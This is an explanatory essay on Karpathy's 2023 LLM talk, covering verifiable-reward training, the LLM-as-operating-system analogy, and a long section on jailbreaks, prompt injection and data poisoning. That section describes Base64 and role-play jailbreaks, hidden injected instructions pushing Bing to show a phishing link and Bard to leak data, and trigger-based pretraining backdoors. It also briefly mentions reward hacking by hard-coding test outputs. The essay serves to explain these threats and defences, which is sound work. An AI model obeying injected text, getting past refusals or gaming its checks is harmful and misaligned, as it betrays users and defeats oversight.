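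He added that AlphaGo had needed 40 days to overcome the best human players. The 40-day figure is actually for AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. An LLM can't easily skip imitation this way. A Go program playing randomly against itself still wins half its games, but a network that writes random tokens will almost never solve a mathematics problem. Karpathy had met the same difficulty with his web agent during his first period at OpenAI.

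Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fulfilled both hopes at once. The model writes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks each one. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts with a weight of 0.75 and lowers it in the others with a weight of 0.25. The update is much like the one in RLHF, but a checker replaces the reward model.

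Willison dates this trend to OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, called the use of checked rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training and thought the difference became obvious with o3 in early 2025. Models learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back when an approach failed. Human contractors could hardly have taught them this by example, because nobody knew what the ideal reasoning for an LLM looked like. The slow mode Karpathy had wanted therefore came from the checked rewards, without a separate tree-search program. Developers could now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer.

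The new stage also used up computation that the companies had intended for pretraining. According to Karpathy, models in 2025 were about the same size as before but had much longer reinforcement learning runs. This counts against his earlier view that better algorithms were a bonus, though the new method was also a new way to use computation.

His caution about narrow domains has held up well. Even after coding agents had won him over, Karpathy (2026) pointed out in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that a leading model might recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, although the point of the trip was to wash the car. Programming has tests that can supply a reward, and AI companies have worked hard on it because it is valuable. In other areas they still depend on human judgement, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still undergo a lot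 of RLHF.

Verifiable rewards can be gamed, although Karpathy's 2025 review described them as "non-gameable". For example, a program can pass the tests without solving the problem if it recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Verifiable rewards are harder to game than a reward model, but their reliability depends on the quality of the check.

### The LLM as an operating system

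Near the end of the video's second part, Karpathy put the tools, images, sound and slow thinking into one diagram. He said it was more accurate to think of an LLM as the kernel process of an emerging operating system than as a chatbot. The kernel is the central part of an operating system and allocates memory and processor time to programs. Karpathy (2023) had already proposed this LLM OS in a post on 28 September, in which he likened seeing LLMs as chatbots to seeing early computers as calculators. That November he posted a mock specification sheet, with GPT-4 Turbo as the processor and its context window of 128,000 tokens as the RAM.

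| Computer | LLM OS |
|---|---|
| Kernel or processor | The LLM |
| RAM | Context window |
| Disk | Stored files and the internet |
| Programs | Browser, calculator, Python interpreter, terminal |
| Peripheral devices | Images, video and sound |
| Network | Other LLMs |
| Windows and macOS | Closed models such as GPT, Claude and Bard |
| Linux | Open models, in 2023 mostly based on Llama |

The memory rows have been the most useful to engineers. An operating system keeps in RAM what its programs are using and moves the rest to disk. *MemGPT*, which appeared in October 2023, a few weeks after Karpathy's first post, describes a system that does something similar for an LLM. As the context window fills up, the surrounding program warns the model, which can save important facts by calling a function. The program then moves older messages into storage, where the model can search for them later.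 This let MemGPT analyse documents longer than the context window and keep track of long conversations.

But the match isn't exact. When a program needs data that has been moved to disk, the operating system detects this and fetches exactly that data. An LLM has to detect that information is missing and generate a suitable search query, and it may do neither. *MemOS* (2025) argues that giving a model functions for reading and writing memory doesn't amount to an operating system, which also needs access control and a record of versions. The paper proposes a system with those features, but the gap it identifies is real.

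The top row is less clear. Karpathy called the LLM a kernel process, but his diagram put it where the processor would be. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025, he compared it to the processor, and by April 2026 he was calling it an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in another language. The later comparisons fit better. Early in 2026, in a post that Willison quoted, Karpathy described "Claws", programs that run on top of agents and handle scheduling, context and persistence. An operating system does those jobs, but in a Claw, ordinary code around the model organises much of that work. NanoClaw, a small example, has a core of about 4,000 lines. A kernel also keeps programs apart and enforces permissions, whereas an LLM processes instructions and data as a single stream of tokens.

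The comparison with Windows and Linux describes the market of 2023 reasonably well, with a few polished closed products and a varied group of open models behind them. However, anyone can rebuild Linux from its source code, while outsiders could run and fine-tune Llama 2 but not reproduce it, because Meta published its parameters but not the text it was trained on. Moving between models is also much easier than moving between operating systems. Karpathy noted in June 2025 that users of Cursor, a programming tool, can switch from GPT to Claude with a drop-down menu, and he saw this as another similarity because many programs run on both Windows and Linux. But developers have to adapt a program for each operating system, while most prompts work at least tolerably on any good model.

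In the same talk, he compared the state of LLMs to computing in the 1960s, when computers were so expensive that many users shared a central machine. He pointed out two differences. Governments and companies were the first to use early computers, but ordinary people took up LLMs first, for questions such as how to boil an egg. LLMs also have a kind of amnesia, because using them does not change their parameters. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, an annotated account of the talk, quotes his suggestion that a model could write itself notes on how to solve problems, as a person might.

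Karpathy's larger claim in the talk was that software written as prompts, which he called Software 3.0, was replacing both ordinary code and older neural networks. Wang disagreed with the emphasis on prompts, because engineers who combined prompts with code had done far better than those who used prompts alone. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, objected that kernels, browsers, games and most business software still ran on conventional code, and that the real change was in how people wrote it. This is a good argument against the 2025 claim but a weaker one against the 2023 diagram, which kept the calculator, the Python interpreter and the terminal as "Software 1.0 tools". In April 2026 Karpathy agreed that neural networks still ran on top of conventional computers. He could imagine the reverse, with ordinary processors assisting a neural network, but expected it to happen "piece by piece".

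## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning in the November 2023 video

The last quarter of the video is about attacks on LLMs. Willison called this part "comprehensive", although Karpathy said he had picked only three types of attack out of many. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. In prompt injection, the attacker is someone who writes material the model will read, and in data poisoning, someone who gets text into the training data.

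### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker controls only the prompt. Karpathy showed four examples in *[1hr Talk] Intro to Large Language Models*. One hid a dangerous question inside a sentimental role play, so that the answer seemed to be part of a harmless story. Another was a request in Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as text. Claude refused the request in English but answered the encoded version. A third used a string of apparent nonsense, and a fourth used an image with a faint noise pattern. Researchers had found both the string and the pattern by optimisation.

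Karpathy mainly explained why the encoded request works. There is so much Base64 on the web that a model learns it in pretraining almost as another language. But the examples that teach it to refuse are mostly in English, so it learns to refuse harmful requests "in English, mostly". Developers can add refusals in other languages, but they may also need examples for each of the many encodings. Images are useful to a model, but they also give attackers another way to attack it.

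Karpathy's explanation doesn't cover the role play, which used plain English to describe an unusual situation. A broader version of it covers both cases. Pretraining gives a model abilities across nearly everything people write, but refusal training uses far fewer examples, so the model may be able to answer harmful requests in situations where it hasn't learned to refuse them. The optimised strings are even harder to defend against. Karpathy said that if developers train a model to refuse one of them, an attacker can rerun the optimisation and find another.

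### Measuring the defences

Later measurements support his doubts about refusal training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested models on a sample of prompts from people the company had asked to attack its safeguards. About 16% of these attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training, and refusal training lowered the success rate only to about 14%. Adding classifiers, separate models that check requests and responses, lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training may still stop most requests from people who aren't trying to get around it.

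The first classifiers checked the request and the response separately, so an attacker could have the model disguise its response in a way that made sense only alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried a classifier that reads both together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new system's queries, so the improvement could partly be luck.

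The final version screens all traffic with a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in as much detail as an unprotected model. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first system. But experts working outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful to the attacker. In the paper's tests, two disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

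Those are a company's tests of its own product. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first on biological misuse and over seven hours for the second. More capable models were not reliably safer, as capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The amount of work developers had put into safeguards mattered most, and they had put more into biology than into most other subjects.

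For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI built a tool that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and calculated the cost of finding a combination that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tool found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These prices assume an attacker with little skill. AI Frontiers, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentions a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Since an attacker can switch to a weaker model, the low prices are probably a better guide to the overall risk than the high ones.

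A reported jailbreak also prompted the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same, and a security executive quoted in Ma's *'It's not a jailbreak'* (2026) called it ordinary defensive work. The government did not lift the controls until 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique.

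### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. In Karpathy's example, someone asked Bing, Microsoft's search assistant, for the best films of 2022. Bing searched the web and listed some films, then told the user they had won a $200 Amazon gift card and should log in through a fraudulent link to claim it. One of the pages Bing had read contained an instruction to include the link. Attackers typically write such instructions in white text on a white background, which people can't see but a program can still read.

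Prompt injection works because the program around the LLM joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of the web pages into one stream of tokens, and the LLM predicts the next token from all of them. Markers can show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. Training can make an LLM much more likely to follow the user than a web page, but it can't guarantee this.

An operating system enforces the boundary by running ordinary programs in a restricted mode, called user space, and giving full privileges only to the kernel. If an ordinary program attempts a privileged operation, the processor stops it, whatever the program's code contains. When Karpathy presented the LLM OS, he said in passing that the context window had an equivalent of user space and kernel space, without explaining what it was. His Bing example a few minutes later counts against the comparison,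 because text from a stranger's web page had the same effect as a command from the user.

Prompt injection can do more damage when the model has more access. Karpathy also described a shared Google document with instructions that made Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, try to send the user's private data to an attacker. Google had already blocked the obvious way to get the data out, but another Google service could be used to get around this.

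### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be fully prevented. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, compares it with SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types text into a form and the site's database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. An LLM has no separate channel for commands, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equally complete solution. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can always trick into using them on the outsider's behalf.

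He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can do. Ordinary code should decide which actions the system may take. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an LLM's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. For example, an assistant reading email from strangers should have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, but blocking known phrases does little because attackers can always reword them. Developers should also log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.

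The rule about privileges is sound, but it limits what an assistant can do. If an assistant loses the ability to send email whenever it reads a stranger's message, it can't reply to that message on its own. Much of the appeal of agents is that they can both read such messages and act on them.

Official advice on agents is correspondingly cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation, the NCSC issued its own interim advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists the main recommendations as human oversight, tightly controlled access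 and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment).

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, also calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams. The company trained an LLM by reinforcement learning to find new injections, then trained the browser agent to resist them. In one test, an agent asked to write an out-of-office reply came across a planted email and instead sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, give it narrow instructions and check any purchase or email before confirming it.

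The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams because people can learn to recognise a scam, while only OpenAI can fix its model. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't make the model easier to fix.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor in a model by controlling some of the text it is trained on. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Karpathy compared the poisoned model to a brainwashed spy in a film who acts on hearing a code phrase. Developers take much of their training text from web pages that strangers control, so keeping every bad document out is hard. Backdoors are also hard to notice after training, since the model behaves normally in any test without the trigger.

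In the study Karpathy showed, researchers poisoned part of a model's fine-tuning data. When the trigger was present, the model gave nonsensical answers or classified a violent threat as harmless. Karpathy said that the study covered only fine-tuning and that he knew of no convincing demonstration of the attack in pretraining, though he thought it was possible in principle.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of pretraining poisoning up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier research had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of the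 length used in the study, and few attackers could place that many.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rest, all of the two smaller sizes, had half or double that. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, written to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token:

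perplexity = e^(average loss)

Text with a perplexity of 200 is as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 200 equally likely tokens.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. A hundred documents were not enough. The attack worked on the largest model even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, a share about 22 times smaller than the 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using a hundred times as much clean data made little difference. The amount of clean data also mattered little when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

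The 2025 study provides much of the demonstration that Karpathy had found missing, but it does not show a complete attack on an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code.

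Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and defenders can inspect that data afterwards. Getting text in may be easier than this argument assumes, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

### Cat and mouse

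Karpathy said that researchers had published defences against all three kinds of attack and that many of his examples might no longer work. He expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other, as in ordinary computer security.

That has been a good description of jailbreaks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that fixed disguises, a group that includes his Base64 example, had almost stopped working, while attacks that adapt to the model's responses still sometimes succeeded. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 documentation that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about, and the institute expected to find more. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases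 but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

The AI Security Institute notes that once a model's parameters are public, users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any classifiers around it, and the developer can't patch copies on other people's computers. This applies to Llama 2, the open model Karpathy used to begin the video.

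The comparison with ordinary security fits prompt injection least well. Google could block a particular way of stealing data from Bard, and OpenAI can train its agent against each new attack, but neither separates instructions from data inside the model. In ordinary security, a fix has sometimes ended a whole class of attack wherever developers applied it, as with SQL injection. The closest equivalent for LLMs so far is to make sure the model can't do anything an attacker would want it to do.

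Defenders have more chances to stop poisoning, because they can filter the text before training and test the model afterwards. But they have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions without knowing the trigger, and if they discover a backdoor only after release, they may have to retrain the model.
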